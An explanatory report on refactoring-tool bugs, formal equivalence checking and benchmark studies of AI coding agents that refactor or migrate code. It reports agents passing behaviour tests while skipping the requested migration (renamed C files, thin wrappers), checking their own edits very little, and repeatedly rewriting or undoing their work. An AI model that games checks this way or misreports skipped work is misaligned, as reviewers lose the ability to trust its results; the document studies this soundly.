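Most tools check only some of the preconditions they need, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (2025), which gives an example from Eclipse. Suppose class A has a function k that returns 10, and its subclass B has its own k that returns 20. B also has a function m that calls super.k(), the parent class's version of k, so m returns 10. A programmer then uses Eclipse to push m down into C, a subclass of B. Eclipse leaves the call unchanged, but super now refers to B, so m returns 20.

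*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) describes a bug in IntelliJ IDEA. The original code reads the first item of a list only if a condition holds. When a programmer extracts this code into a new function, IntelliJ passes the first item as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it calls a function, so the program now reads the item before it checks the condition, and crashes if the list is empty. Even experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the first bug report.

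In *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* (2013), Soares, Gheyi and Massoni looked for such faults by applying refactorings to automatically generated Java programs. According to *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025), they found 57 bugs that caused compilation errors and 63 that changed behaviour in 29 refactorings. The bugs that changed behaviour are more dangerous because the programmer gets no warning.

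*Systematic testing of refactoring engines on real software projects* later applied Eclipse's refactorings at many places in well-known programs and reported 77 new bugs for Java and 43 for C. It looked for refactorings that failed or left code that didn't compile, so these counts exclude silent changes of behaviour. *Bugs in the Shadows* also describes a study of 518 bugs in Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans, which led its researchers to 130 previously unknown bugs in the latest versions.

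None of these counts shows how often an ordinary refactoring goes wrong, since some bugs may appear only in very unusual code. A tool also has an advantage over an agent that retypes the code, because the tool makes the same mistake every time and one correction fixes it for everybody.

*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a Rust refactoring tool that checks its own edits by trying to prove that the old and new code are equivalent. This kind of check doesn't depend on how the edit was made, so it can also cover code that an agent rewrote freely.

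### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An equivalence checker usually works by looking for a difference. It gives a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, the task of finding an input x in the stated range for which

**old(x) ≠ new(x)**

If the solver finds an input on which the versions differ, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the versions agree on the whole range. It may also run out of time without establishing either.

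Suppose an agent is refactoring a Java function that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers, and replaces (a + b) / 2 with a + (b − a) / 2. The two expressions are equal in school algebra, but Java's whole-number division drops any fraction, and its 32-bit int can't hold a number larger than 2,147,483,647. If a and b are both 2,000,000,000, their sum of 4,000,000,000 is too large and wraps around to −294,967,296, so the old version returns −147,483,648. The new version returns 2,000,000,000.

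There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A solver can instead treat each number as 32 unknown bits and write the arithmetic as logical conditions on those bits. It can then rule out huge groups of pairs at once.

The answer depends on the range of inputs in the contract:

| Range of inputs | Do the versions agree? | Counterexample (old result, new result) |
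|---|---|---|
| Any two 32-bit numbers | No | a = b = 2,000,000,000 (−147,483,648 and 2,000,000,000) |
| Neither number is negative, and a + b fits | No | a = 3, b = 0 (1 and 2) |
| a ≤ b, and a + b fits | No | a = −3, b = 0 (−1 and −2) |
| 0 ≤ a ≤ b, and a + b fits | Yes | None exists |

The two counterexamples in the middle come from rounding. Java drops the fraction, so half of 3 is 1 and half of −3 is −1.

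The last row has a short proof. Let b = a + d, where d is zero or more. The old version halves 2a + d, which gives a plus half of d, with any fraction dropped. The new version computes the same value. Neither calculation overflows, because the largest number in either is a + b, which fits.

If a and b are positions in a list of a few thousand invoices, with a always before b, the agent's change is a correct refactoring. If they can be any numbers, the change breaks the contract, and correcting the overflow needs a separate "fix" step. Anyone who relies on the narrower assumption also has to check that every caller meets it, because the proof doesn't cover a caller that passes the numbers in the wrong order.

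### Programs that no checker can settle

The averaging question had a finite number of inputs and no loops. For programs in general, as Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *EquiBench*, no algorithm can always finish and correctly decide whether two programs are equivalent. This follows from the halting problem. Suppose the old version of a function returns 0 for every whole number n. The new version runs a program P for n steps and returns 1 if P has finished by then, and 0 otherwise. The two versions differ on some n exactly when P eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore tell, for any program, whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

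Particular pairs of programs can still be easy to check, and tools get useful answers by accepting some limitations. Many limit how many repetitions of a loop they check. A checker that follows each loop for at most 14 repetitions will miss a fault that affects only invoices with 15 or more lines.

Checkers for database queries often limit the amount of data instead. These queries are usually written in SQL, and programmers may have to rewrite many of them when they migrate a database. *VeriEQL* (2024) translates two SQL queries into a formula and uses a solver to search for a small database on which their results differ. It also accounts for the database's rules. For example, a query that lists customer numbers and one that lists them without duplicates are equivalent only if no two customers can share a number.

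*Bound to be Complete* (2026) states what its limit of b distinct rows per table guarantees. If two queries differ on some database within that limit, the tool finds a counterexample, provided that it supports the queries and the solver can handle the formula. If they differ only on larger databases, it may find nothing. Suppose one query lists customers with at least three orders and the other lists those with at least four. With b = 2, both lists are always empty, so the queries look equivalent. With b = 3, the tool can build a customer with three orders, who appears in only one list.

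Another option is to accept only a restricted kind of program. *Heimdall* (2026) moves eBPF programs from C to Rust and counts a migration as successful only after a formal equivalence check. eBPF programs run inside the Linux kernel, which rejects any program it can't confirm will finish.

When a loop has no fixed limit on its number of passes, the checker needs an invariant that connects the two programs. Suppose the old code multiplies a price by i in pass i of a loop, and the new code adds the price to a running total t in each pass. The invariant is t = price × i. As in Hoare's division example, each pass preserves it, so the two programs agree however long the loop runs. Human experts used to find such invariants. An AI model can now suggest them at little risk, since the checker rejects any that don't hold.

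Compiler engineers have used this kind of check for decades. In translation validation, a checker compares each compiled program with its source, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is always right. Alive2 does this for LLVM, a compiler framework used for C and Rust, but it checks loops only up to a limited number of iterations. It can't settle every case. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* that Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs of one AI tool for speeding up loops, though some of the others may also have been correct.

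Regression verification uses the previous version of a program as the reference. It works well for small edits because the checker can match the corresponding parts of the two versions and focus on the rest.

### Whether a model can judge by reading

Asking a language model whether the two versions are equivalent would take much less effort. Li and colleagues tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of which were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, o3-mini, scored 78.0%. In the two hardest of six categories, the best scores were 62.3% and 68.8%. The models tended to classify programs as different when their structure had changed a lot, even if their behaviour had not.

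Those models are old now. In *SCRBench* (2026), the stronger models scored close to perfect on the same kind of question. But some mistakes remain, including the kind that would let a broken refactoring through. In *ScratchLens* (2026), which used programs in the teaching language Scratch, the strongest language model scored 0.977 but still called eight differing pairs equivalent.

An overall score can hide this kind of mistake. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) used human-written programs from programming contests and scored equivalent and differing pairs separately. One small model, Mistral-7B, recognised every equivalent pair but only 2% to 3% of the differing ones, because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. GPT-o4-mini was much better, but when one of two C++ programs was faulty, it still called the pair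 equivalent 17% of the time. It also changed its answers when they repeated the same question. A team that wants to rely on a model's verdict should first measure how often that model accepts pairs that differ.

A correct verdict can also come with a wrong argument. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gives an example with two programs that calculate a row of pixels. The old program resets the variables x and y to zero at the end of each pixel, and the new one does it at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its argument relied on the false claim that x and y are the same in both programs whenever the outer loop begins a pass. In one run, x was 0 in the old program and 5 in the new one at the start of the second pass.

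Wang, Miltner and Chen then had five recent models write their arguments as formal proofs that software could check step by step. The models gave the right verdict in 90.6% of 1,000 attempts, but every pair was equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. Only 56.4% of their first proofs passed. When the models could revise their proofs using the checker's error messages, 79.7% passed, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. The models were poor substitutes for the checker, accepting 27 of 411 individual claims that the solver had refuted.

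Adding a model's opinion to a formal check can weaken it. Ye and colleagues mention a system that combined a limited-loop checker with a language model judge and accepted 33.8% of the programs it should have rejected.

### Equivalence proofs written by agents

Agents are more useful for writing proofs than for giving verdicts, because proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean can check a proof. They accept it only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it.

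In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) used agents to check AI-written ports from C to Rust. C and Rust have no common mathematical definition, so their tool, R2C2, first compiles both programs into LLVM's intermediate language. An agent then writes a Rocq proof that the Rust program refines the C program, meaning that the Rust program can do only what the C program could also have done. The agent can edit only its own proof files and isn't allowed to weaken the theorem.

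The researchers tried this on 519 programs, which were 13 lines long on average:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved correct for every permitted input | 486 |
| Genuine counterexample | 3 |
| False counterexample | 23 |
| No result, because the program used an unsupported feature | 7 |

One of the faulty ports is of a C program that stores the length of a text as a 32-bit number. If a text has 4,294,967,299 characters, the stored length wraps around to 3, so the C program copies three characters and continues. The Rust program goes through the whole text and crashes. A tester would need a text of over 4 gigabytes to notice. The other two ports crash when the computer runs out of memory, whereas the C versions get an error value that they can handle. Kim, Ryu and Hong point out that some users might accept this difference.

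A check took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, but half cost $1.09 or less. The most expensive, for a program with three nested loops, took over five and a half hours and cost $44.31. Larger programs also take longer to check. For a 312-line library that compresses images, the agent needed 12.6 hours for the function that reads a file and 7 hours for the one that writes it. A billing module with thousands of lines is well beyond what the researchers tried.

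The comparison with an older checker, VERT, shows how much a checker's results depend on its set-up. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 of the ports that R2C2 proved correct, and none was genuine. In 65 cases it had tried invalid inputs, such as a list together with the wrong length. In 32 it required identical results even where C permits any behaviour, and in the remaining 23 it had altered the programs before comparing them.

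Ye and colleagues asked agents to make Lean programs faster and required a proof for every rewrite that old(x) = new(x) for every valid x. "Optimize" doesn't normally promise that results stay the same. The agents sped up 156 of 189 short functions, although the median speed-up over all 189 was only about 12%. One original function counted every item in a list before looking for one that fills more than half of it. The agent's version stops as soon as one count passes half the length, and its proof shows that two different items can't both pass that mark.

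The agents also wrote 92 proved rewrites for 17 real applications. Few applications exist in Lean, so other agents had first ported these from C, C++, Go and Rust. Nobody proved that the ports were right. Across 40 ported programs, including these 17, the ports passed 87.7% of the tests that the originals passed. Each optimized version therefore matches its port exactly but may not match the original program. The optimized applications were typically about six times slower than the originals.

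In other projects, the theorem doesn't compare the new version with the old one. An AI converted the C compression library zlib to Lean, and according to slides from Lean (2026), the main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original data. This is the same round trip as in the conditions for "back up" and "migrate". A compressor that left the data unchanged could satisfy the theorem if the decompressor did the same. The connection to the original library comes from zlib's test suite, which the AI's version also passed.

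*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a larger port. In about six weeks, agents working in parallel moved a C compiler from Rocq to Lean, along with the proof that it compiles programs correctly. The new proof covers only the new compiler, so the project used independent audits, which can miss discrepancies, to check that the new definitions and theorems still matched the old ones.

Theorem's *lf-lean* avoids that gap for a simpler source, a Rocq textbook called *Logical Foundations*. Its software uses the original Rocq code to generate a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy, so nobody has to write the specification by hand. Gross, who worked on the project, reports in an online forum that the AI translated 1,237 of 1,276 statements and proved them equivalent (Spitters and Gross, 2026). Theorem estimates that this took 2 days of human work instead of 2.75 years, according to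 a passage quoted in alpaylan's discussion thread *Lf-lean*. A commenter there objects that the book covers only the basics.

Agents can also prove a transformation correct once, for every program it will handle. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code did this for one stage of a compiler. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a similar proof of 5,300 lines, but the agent had their proof as a template, and Paraskevopoulou guided it. For a transformation that many people use, such as "rename", one such proof could prevent many bug reports.

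Proofs also need upkeep. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring* (2026) found that a valid Lean proof can stop working after a refactoring that changes no behaviour. Many of these proofs could be repaired by changing one name, but a plan to refactor proved code should still include a step to repair and rerun the proofs.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof is about a mathematical model of a program, and the model can differ from the real language. This explains R2C2's 23 false counterexamples. In 20 of them, a number in the C program overflowed. The C standard allows a program to do anything in that case, so any behavior in the Rust port is acceptable. But the compiler had already chosen one result, and R2C2 treated it as required. In C, the old version of the averaging example would have no defined result for two numbers of 2,000,000,000, so that pair would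 no longer count against the new version.

An error in the model could also make a wrong port look right. R2C2 depends on written descriptions of 103 library functions and built-in operations, and on input limits that the researchers chose by hand for each program. If one of those descriptions is wrong, Rocq will still accept the proof.

The environment is usually outside the model too. In *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me), an agent attacked the Lean version of zlib with more than 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory faults in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program needs to run, and another flaw in an unproved part of the library. Ye and colleagues likewise trust Lean's compiler and runtime, and leave out functions that read files or use the network.

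Even the proof assistant can be wrong. In July 2026 someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and an independent checker accepted it. Three days later, a programmer traced this to a kernel bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another Lean bug, which the next version fixed. Such bugs are rare, and ordinary proofs are unlikely to depend on one. But an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts something is more likely to run into one, so it makes sense to keep proofs and recheck them after each update to the checker.

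The theorem defines which behavior is compared, so a proof that compares only invoices doesn't show that the log line that triggers alerts is unchanged. A theorem can also compare too much. R2C2 matches the file operations of the two programs one by one, so if the C program reads a file in several pieces and the Rust port reads it all at once, the proof fails even though both programs get the same data.

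## How often AI agents change behaviour when they refactor

Few agents prove their refactorings correct, so most evidence of how often they break something comes from researchers who tested the results. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) describes the largest such experiment, which used 24,620 solutions to programming-contest problems, each a single file of C++, Java or Python. An agent refactored every program in two separate runs. In one it had only a plain instruction to make the code easier to maintain, and in the other it could also consult a tool that lists a program's faults. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model small enough for one graphics chip, and never saw the contest's tests.

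Under the plain instruction, 62.1% of the C++ programs, 77.2% of the Java programs and 82.4% of the Python programs passed all their tests after refactoring. Of the 3,726 C++ programs that failed, 1,341 no longer compiled, 887 crashed or timed out, and 1,498 ran normally but gave a wrong answer.

A program that gives wrong answers can go into use unnoticed, unlike one that doesn't compile. Wrong answers occurred in 15.2% of all C++ runs, 12.6% of Java runs and 12.1% of Python runs, so the three languages differ less on this measure than in their pass rates. Including crashes and timeouts, which are also changes in behaviour, raises the shares to 24.3%, 15.0% and 15.8%.

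The agent could have caught the compile errors by compiling its code, but it seems to have checked very little. In a sample of seven session logs, it tried to run the refactored program only once. That attempt failed because its makeshift test was faulty, and it ran a syntax check instead.

### Why extracting code is riskier than renaming

The guided runs used a tool from CodeScene, a company that sells code analysis. The tool scores each file from 1 to 10 and lists problems such as overlong functions. The agent was told to keep editing until the list was empty. With this guidance, the pass rates fell to 59.8% for C++, 68.6% for Java and 78.7% for Python.

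The C++ figure is misleading because it includes 618 guided runs in which the agent produced no file, nearly always because the connection to the tool had failed. Without those runs, 63.8% of the guided C++ programs passed, slightly more than under the plain instruction, although the missing programs tended to be longer. Few Java and Python runs ended without a file, and the fall in their pass rates was mostly real. Wrong answers rose from 12.6% to 19.1% of the Java runs and from 12.1% to 15.5% of the Python runs.

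The extra faults probably arose because the tool led the agent to make a different kind of edit. Under the plain instruction, renaming variables made up 41% of the edits in Java and 57% in Python, while extracting a method (moving lines of code into a new function) made up only 6% and 5%. With the tool, extraction rose to 45% of the edits in Java and 24% in Python. The guided agent also changed fewer lines in every language, so the extra faults can't be due to more editing.

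Suppose the billing module adds up an invoice in a loop that runs `total = total + price` on each pass. To rename `total`, an agent has to change every use of the name and choose a new one that doesn't clash with an existing name. If it misses a use, the Java compiler will usually report an error.

Extracting the line is harder. The agent might move it into a new function, addLine(total, price), and call that function from the loop. But a Java function receives its own copy of a number, so addLine changes only the copy. The program still compiles, but the loop's total stays at zero for every invoice. For the extraction to work, the new function has to return the sum and the loop has to store it.

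Renaming is less likely to change a program's behaviour, but it also improves the code less. Only 47% of the Java programs had a better CodeScene score after the plain runs, compared with 82% after the guided ones. With guidance, the share that both passed the tests and improved their score rose from 33.6% to 54.8% in Java, from 17.6% to 42.8% in C++ and from 34.4% to 60.3% in Python. Measuring only the pass rate therefore favours agents that make minor changes.

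The improvement figures warrant caution because Borg works at CodeScene and the study used the same score to guide the agent and to judge its work. An agent can also raise a score by trading one fault for another. In the guided Java runs, functions with too many arguments increased from 1,080 to 4,825 because the agent split up long functions and had to pass many values between the pieces. The pass rates are easier to trust, since they come from the contest's own tests and don't favour the tool.

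Guidance also worked worst on the code that most needed refactoring. Below a score of about 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python, the guided agent was less likely than the unguided one to produce a working improvement. These thresholds are rough because few programs scored that low. A plausible explanation is that the lines an agent extracts from tangled code depend on many others, which gives the agent more chances to make the addLine mistake.

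### Results for newer models

A small model's results are weak evidence of what the best agents can do. FrontierRefactor, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues for speeding up programs, covers the newest models in this group of studies. Its 60 tasks range from single functions to whole repositories. Six models attempted each task three times without seeing the tests, which compared return values, errors and printed output with those of the original program.

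DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash preserved behaviour in 80.0% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 79.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 78.9%. The other three were GPT-5.6 Sol at 70.0%, Claude Fable 5 at 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 57.2%.

The top models preserved behaviour in all three attempts on 65.0% to 73.3% of the tasks. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, all three would succeed on about 51% of tasks. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, so an agent that has failed a task once has a lower chance of succeeding on a second try than its average success rate.

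Half of the tasks required porting the program to Rust or Go, and only 57.0% of those attempts preserved behaviour. When agents stayed in the original language, the average for all six models was 86.5%. Those same-language tasks are closer to refactoring, though programmers usually refactor to make code clearer, and an agent trying to make code faster may make bolder changes.

Agents that stayed in the original language did better on whole repositories (95.4%) than on single functions (79.6%). This may be because the benchmark defines behaviour differently at each scale. It counts every value a single function returns, but only the commands, output and files of a whole program, so an agent can change much of a repository's internal code without affecting what the benchmark counts as behaviour. The repository score is also based on only six tasks.

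The behaviour test did not cover running time, although the agents were trying to make the programs faster. Of the 774 attempts that preserved behaviour, 208 made the program slower, and one C++ image reader became about thirty times slower. Under a contract with a time limit, like the one for the billing module, some of these might have counted as failures.

### Scores that measure more than behaviour

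Other benchmarks take their tasks from real projects, but their headline scores often combine behaviour preservation with other criteria. *SWE Atlas* has 70 refactoring tasks. To pass one, an agent must pass the tests and a review by a language model, which checks, for example, whether the agent removed the old code. In a common set-up, eight models scored between 10.0% and 38.6%. *SWE Atlas* reports that each would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks on tests alone, so most of the shortfall is due to unfinished work.

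A failed test doesn't always mean that the old behaviour has changed. One task asked for a new function that would run a piece of source code once and return the stored result on later calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a function that ran the code again every time, and it failed a hidden test in all three attempts. The new function broke the change condition because it didn't do what the task required, but the test didn't check whether the program's existing behaviour had changed.

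*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 refactoring tasks. GPT-5.2 had the best result, 41.2%. The tests check that the agent has carried out the refactoring, so an agent that did nothing would preserve all behaviour and still be expected to fail. GPT-5.2 therefore did not necessarily break the programs in the 58.8% of tasks it failed.

The agents' most common problem was stopping too early. The human solutions changed 11.5 source files on average. On the larger tasks, the two models that Shi and colleagues examined in detail edited the central files but missed others that needed the same change. A missed file can also break behaviour, for example if it still calls a renamed function by its old name.

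For *CODETASTE* (2026), Thillen, Mündler and colleagues collected 100 large refactorings by human developers, which changed 92 files on average, and gave agents detailed instructions for each. They scored separately whether the project's tests still passed and how much of the requested change the agent made, which makes their results more useful here.

GPT-5.2 passed the tests in 76.0% of tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini in 47.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.0%. GPT-5.2 did better than Sonnet 4.5 even though it ran the tests less often while working. It tended to edit each place individually, while Sonnet 4.5 used search-and-replace commands across the whole project, which are quick but can change text that only looks like the intended target.

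The test score compares the numbers of passing and failing tests with those for the original program and the human's version. Because it compares only totals, a repaired test can hide a newly broken one. A row count has the same limitation when used to check a migration.

In a second version of the tasks, the instructions named only the area of the code to improve. Without a separate planning stage, no agent scored above 7.9% on a combined measure of passing the tests and matching the human's refactoring. The agents seldom broke the tests, so the low scores came mainly from choosing different changes than the human did. Refactoring doesn't require matching a particular human's design, and a different design can be just as good.

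The trade-off between safety and the size of the changes appeared again when the agents had to write a plan first. Three of the models changed two to three times as much code. The pass rate fell by up to 23 percentage points, and it fell most for the small Qwen3 model that Hagatulah and colleagues also used. GPT-5.2's pass rate didn't fall, so stronger models may be able to make larger changes without breaking more code.

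### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The table lists the results that come closest to measuring preserved behaviour.

| Study | Task | Model | What the tests required | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagatulah and colleagues, October 2026, plain instruction | Make a one-file program easier to maintain, without seeing the tests | Qwen3-Coder-30B | The program compiles and passes every contest test | C++ 62.1%, Java 77.2%, Python 82.4% |
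| The same study, guided | The same, with CodeScene's tool | Qwen3-Coder-30B | The same | C++ 59.8%, Java 68.6%, Python 78.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026, original language | Make code faster, without seeing the tests | Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | The same results and errors as the original | 86.5% |
| The same study, all 60 tasks | The same, with half the programs rewritten in Rust or Go | Top models | The same, in all three attempts | 65.0% to 73.3% |
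| Thillen and colleagues, 2026 | Carry out a large refactoring from detailed instructions, with the tests available | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About as many passing and failing tests as before | 76.0%, 47.0%, 43.0% |
| *SWE Atlas*, 2026, tests only | Refactor part of a real project | Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | No relevant test newly fails, and hidden tests for the task pass | 60% to 80% |
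| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Refactor code across several files | GPT-5.2, the best of six | All tests pass, including checks that the refactoring took place | 41.2% |

An average of these numbers would have no clear meaning. GPT-5.2 appears twice, with 76.0% and 41.2%, and the gap reflects the tests and tasks more than the model. The software around the model also matters, and in a simpler set-up GPT-5.2 completed only 21.8% of Shi and colleagues' tasks.

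Test results can also understate or overstate how often agents silently change behaviour. Tests miss some behaviour changes, as Dristi and Dwyer found, but a failure can come from a compile error, a missing file or an unfinished new function.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Thillen and colleagues deliberately looked for very large changes, whereas a contest program fits in one file. Neither is a random sample of what programmers ask agents to do. Comparisons within one study, such as GPT-5.2 against Sonnet 4.5 on the same 100 tasks or the plain instruction against the guided one, are much more reliable.

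In nearly every result in the table, at least one attempt in eight fails its tests, even with recent models. For most ordinary requests, then, a reviewer can't assume that a step preserved behaviour just because it's called "refactor" and a good model carried it out.

These studies don't establish whether people would do better than agents, because the human results are perfect or nearly perfect by design. Wang and colleagues report that human experts' solutions succeeded on every task, but these were reference solutions, chosen as examples of what is possible. Shi and colleagues discarded any task whose human solution failed the tests. Thillen and colleagues used the human's version to set the pass mark.

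A fair comparison would give programmers the same tasks under the same conditions, including the contest programs without their tests, and count the failures. Programmers would surely fail some tasks too, since most engineers in the Microsoft survey saw regressions as a risk. Without that comparison, the agents' failure rates don't show that an agent is a worse choice than a human colleague.

### What agents change in real projects

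In benchmarks, the refactoring is assigned, but in real projects agents and the people directing them decide what to change. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,998 code changes by agents in 1,613 open-source Java projects. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of these changes.

The revised version of this paper gives only weak evidence that agents mostly make superficial edits, though other researchers cite it for that claim. Edits confined to the inside of a function, such as renaming a variable, made up 27.6% of the agents' refactorings, compared with 24.4% of human refactorings in an earlier study. Edits that alter both a function's interface and its contents, such as extracting a method, made up 20.0% for agents and 20.7% for humans. The agents did rename variables more often, at 7.6% of refactorings against 3.3% for humans.

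In the contest programs, over half of the unguided edits were of the first kind. Contest code often has very short variable names, which may have led to more renaming than ordinary business software would. The proportion of safe to risky edits may therefore differ in real projects.

Horikawa and colleagues measured what kinds of edits the agents made and how those edits affected code quality, but not whether the edits were correct. Projects accepted 86.9% of the agents' proposed changes. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the agents preserved behaviour, because a project can accept a change whose fault nobody has noticed.

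The study does show that it can be hard to tell which changes are supposed to preserve behaviour. Of the refactorings, 36.6% were in changes whose descriptions didn't indicate any refactoring. The agents had probably tidied nearby code while adding a feature or fixing a bug, so the old and new versions weren't supposed to behave the same way.

The descriptions that did signal refactoring aren't reliable either, because the search terms were broad and included "fix", "add" and "change". A language model sorted these 3,907 changes by purpose and classed 446 (11.4%) as bug fixes.

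### Agents that keep refactoring

Each round of edits is another chance to break something, so it matters whether an agent stops when the code needs no more changes. For *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code small programs that were already in good condition, including 50 standard algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated user then asked the agent ten times in a row to refactor the code, without saying what to change or why.

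Across five models and 3,000 requests, the agents left the code alone only 454 times, or about 15%. Agents rewrote up to 31 times as much code as the original program contained before they first stopped. Some resumed editing after declaring the work complete. Others added functions and later removed them, or deleted code and then restored it.

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Measures of complexity and other code faults then levelled off, while the programs' parts became more dependent on one another. More reasoning effort didn't solve the problem, and the pattern also appeared in large open-source projects. When the simulated user gave specific directions, as an experienced developer would, the agents rewrote even more before stopping.

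This was a deliberately difficult test. Few people would ask for the same thing ten times, and an agent might reasonably take the repetition to mean that the user wasn't satisfied. Jiang and colleagues measured how much the agents edited and whether they undid their own work, so their six measures don't show how often the code's behaviour changed.

The risk can still add up. If each round had an independent 5% chance of breaking the program and no later round repaired the damage, ten rounds would break it about 40% of the time. The rounds after the first would add to this risk while barely improving the code.

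## How often AI agents break or skip a code migration

A code migration moves a program to a new stack, meaning the language, framework, build tools or operating environment it depends on. Agents tend to edit more than they need to when refactoring, but in a migration some leave the old code in place. An agent that returns the old program unchanged will pass every test of the program's behaviour without having migrated anything.

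Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, call this problem "blindness" and built a benchmark that checks for it. To solve a task, an agent has to meet two conditions. The migration condition is that the new stack builds the finished product and the old stack is gone, both from the project's files and from everything the build uses. The preservation condition is

**O(new) = O(old)**

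where O returns everything that an outsider can observe about the product, such as its output, a web server's replies or the list of files it installs. Together they form the change condition and preservation condition of a contract for "migrate", with O in the place of f.

The 20 tasks use real open-source projects with between 803 and 358,006 lines of code. Seven change the language, for example by rewriting the C compression library zlib in Java. Seven replace the framework, three move the program to a different environment, and three replace the build tools. The agents worked alone for 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task. They had no internet access, but they had the original program and could run it any number of times.

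### How the benchmark judges a migration

A language model first audits the project by reading the old and new code and answering five to ten questions, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times. The majority answer counts, and the whole run fails if it fails any question.

The new version must then pass all 130,118 fixed characterization tests, which are based on the original programs and which the agents never see.

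Runs that pass both stages go to six other coding agents, called verifiers. Each verifier has an hour to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. Five search an assigned area, such as the web addresses that a server answers, and the sixth can search anywhere. To reject a migration, a verifier must supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the result must repeat three times.

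### Where 520 runs stopped

Hong and colleagues tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 26 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 20 tasks once, making 520 runs. Of these, 340 passed the audit, 88 of those also passed every fixed check, and 28 of those 88 (5.4% of all runs) also withstood all six verifiers. On 13 of the tasks, no run succeeded.

| What the task replaced | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every fixed check | Also withstood all six verifiers |
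|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Operating environment | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| All tasks | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 |

In 252 runs, the agents completed the migration but changed some behaviour. In 30 others, they preserved all the behaviour that the fixed checks cover but, according to the audit, did not migrate the code. Another 150 runs failed both the audit and some of the fixed checks. With the fixed checks alone, 118 runs would have received a perfect score, including the 30 that failed only the audit.

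An agent can change a project's files and still skip the migration. For example, it can copy a C file under a new name, or write a thin Rust wrapper that passes every call to the old C code. A reviewer who sees a folder full of Rust files might not notice that the migration was skipped.

Five of the 30 runs, all from a task to rewrite cmark, a C program that converts formatted text, in Rust, are harder to classify. All five removed the C and passed all 4,184 checks. They failed only the audit question of whether Rust was really the implementation, because they had copied the C program statement by statement, including its manual memory management. Code written this way gives up Rust's main attraction, a compiler that can rule out many memory errors. Hong and colleagues count these runs as not migrated, although they were migrated under a plain reading of "the old stack is gone". If the reason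 for a migration is memory safety, the change condition should require it, since an agent can replace every line of C without providing it.

The table also shows that different migrations fail at different points. Replacing the build tools leaves most of the product's code unchanged, so over half of the runs that passed the audit also passed the fixed checks. The verifiers then found differences in 28 of those 34 runs, a higher share than for any other kind of task. An agent that changes the programming language has to rebuild every behaviour, and only 12 of the 100 audited runs passed the fixed checks.

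Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding on 5 of 20 tasks at its second-highest effort setting. Its score there was 47.0 out of 100, higher than its 25% success rate because the score includes partial credit for migrations that a verifier proved wrong. A run earns 40 points for passing the audit and every fixed check, plus 10 for each verifier that finds nothing wrong. At the highest setting, the same model succeeded on only 3 tasks, but with one attempt per task, that difference could easily be chance.

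### One wrong check in 21,769

One task is to move a sample blogging site from the Vue framework to React. On the original site, a visitor who opens "/" ends up at "/#/", but in the React version the visitor stays at "/". Runs by four models passed 21,768 of the task's 21,769 checks and failed only the check for this address. Hong and colleagues say the change breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site.

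Fixed checks could catch this because anyone who runs the original site sees the address change. Other breaches were found only when a verifier searched for them. ChartMuseum is a server that stores software packages, which users can upload either through a web form or as a raw file. The server tells the two apart by reading a label on each request called Content-Type. The original reads the label up to the first space or semicolon, but one migrated version read up to the first semicolon only. If a user's program put a space before the semicolon, the new server sent the upload to the wrong part of its code.

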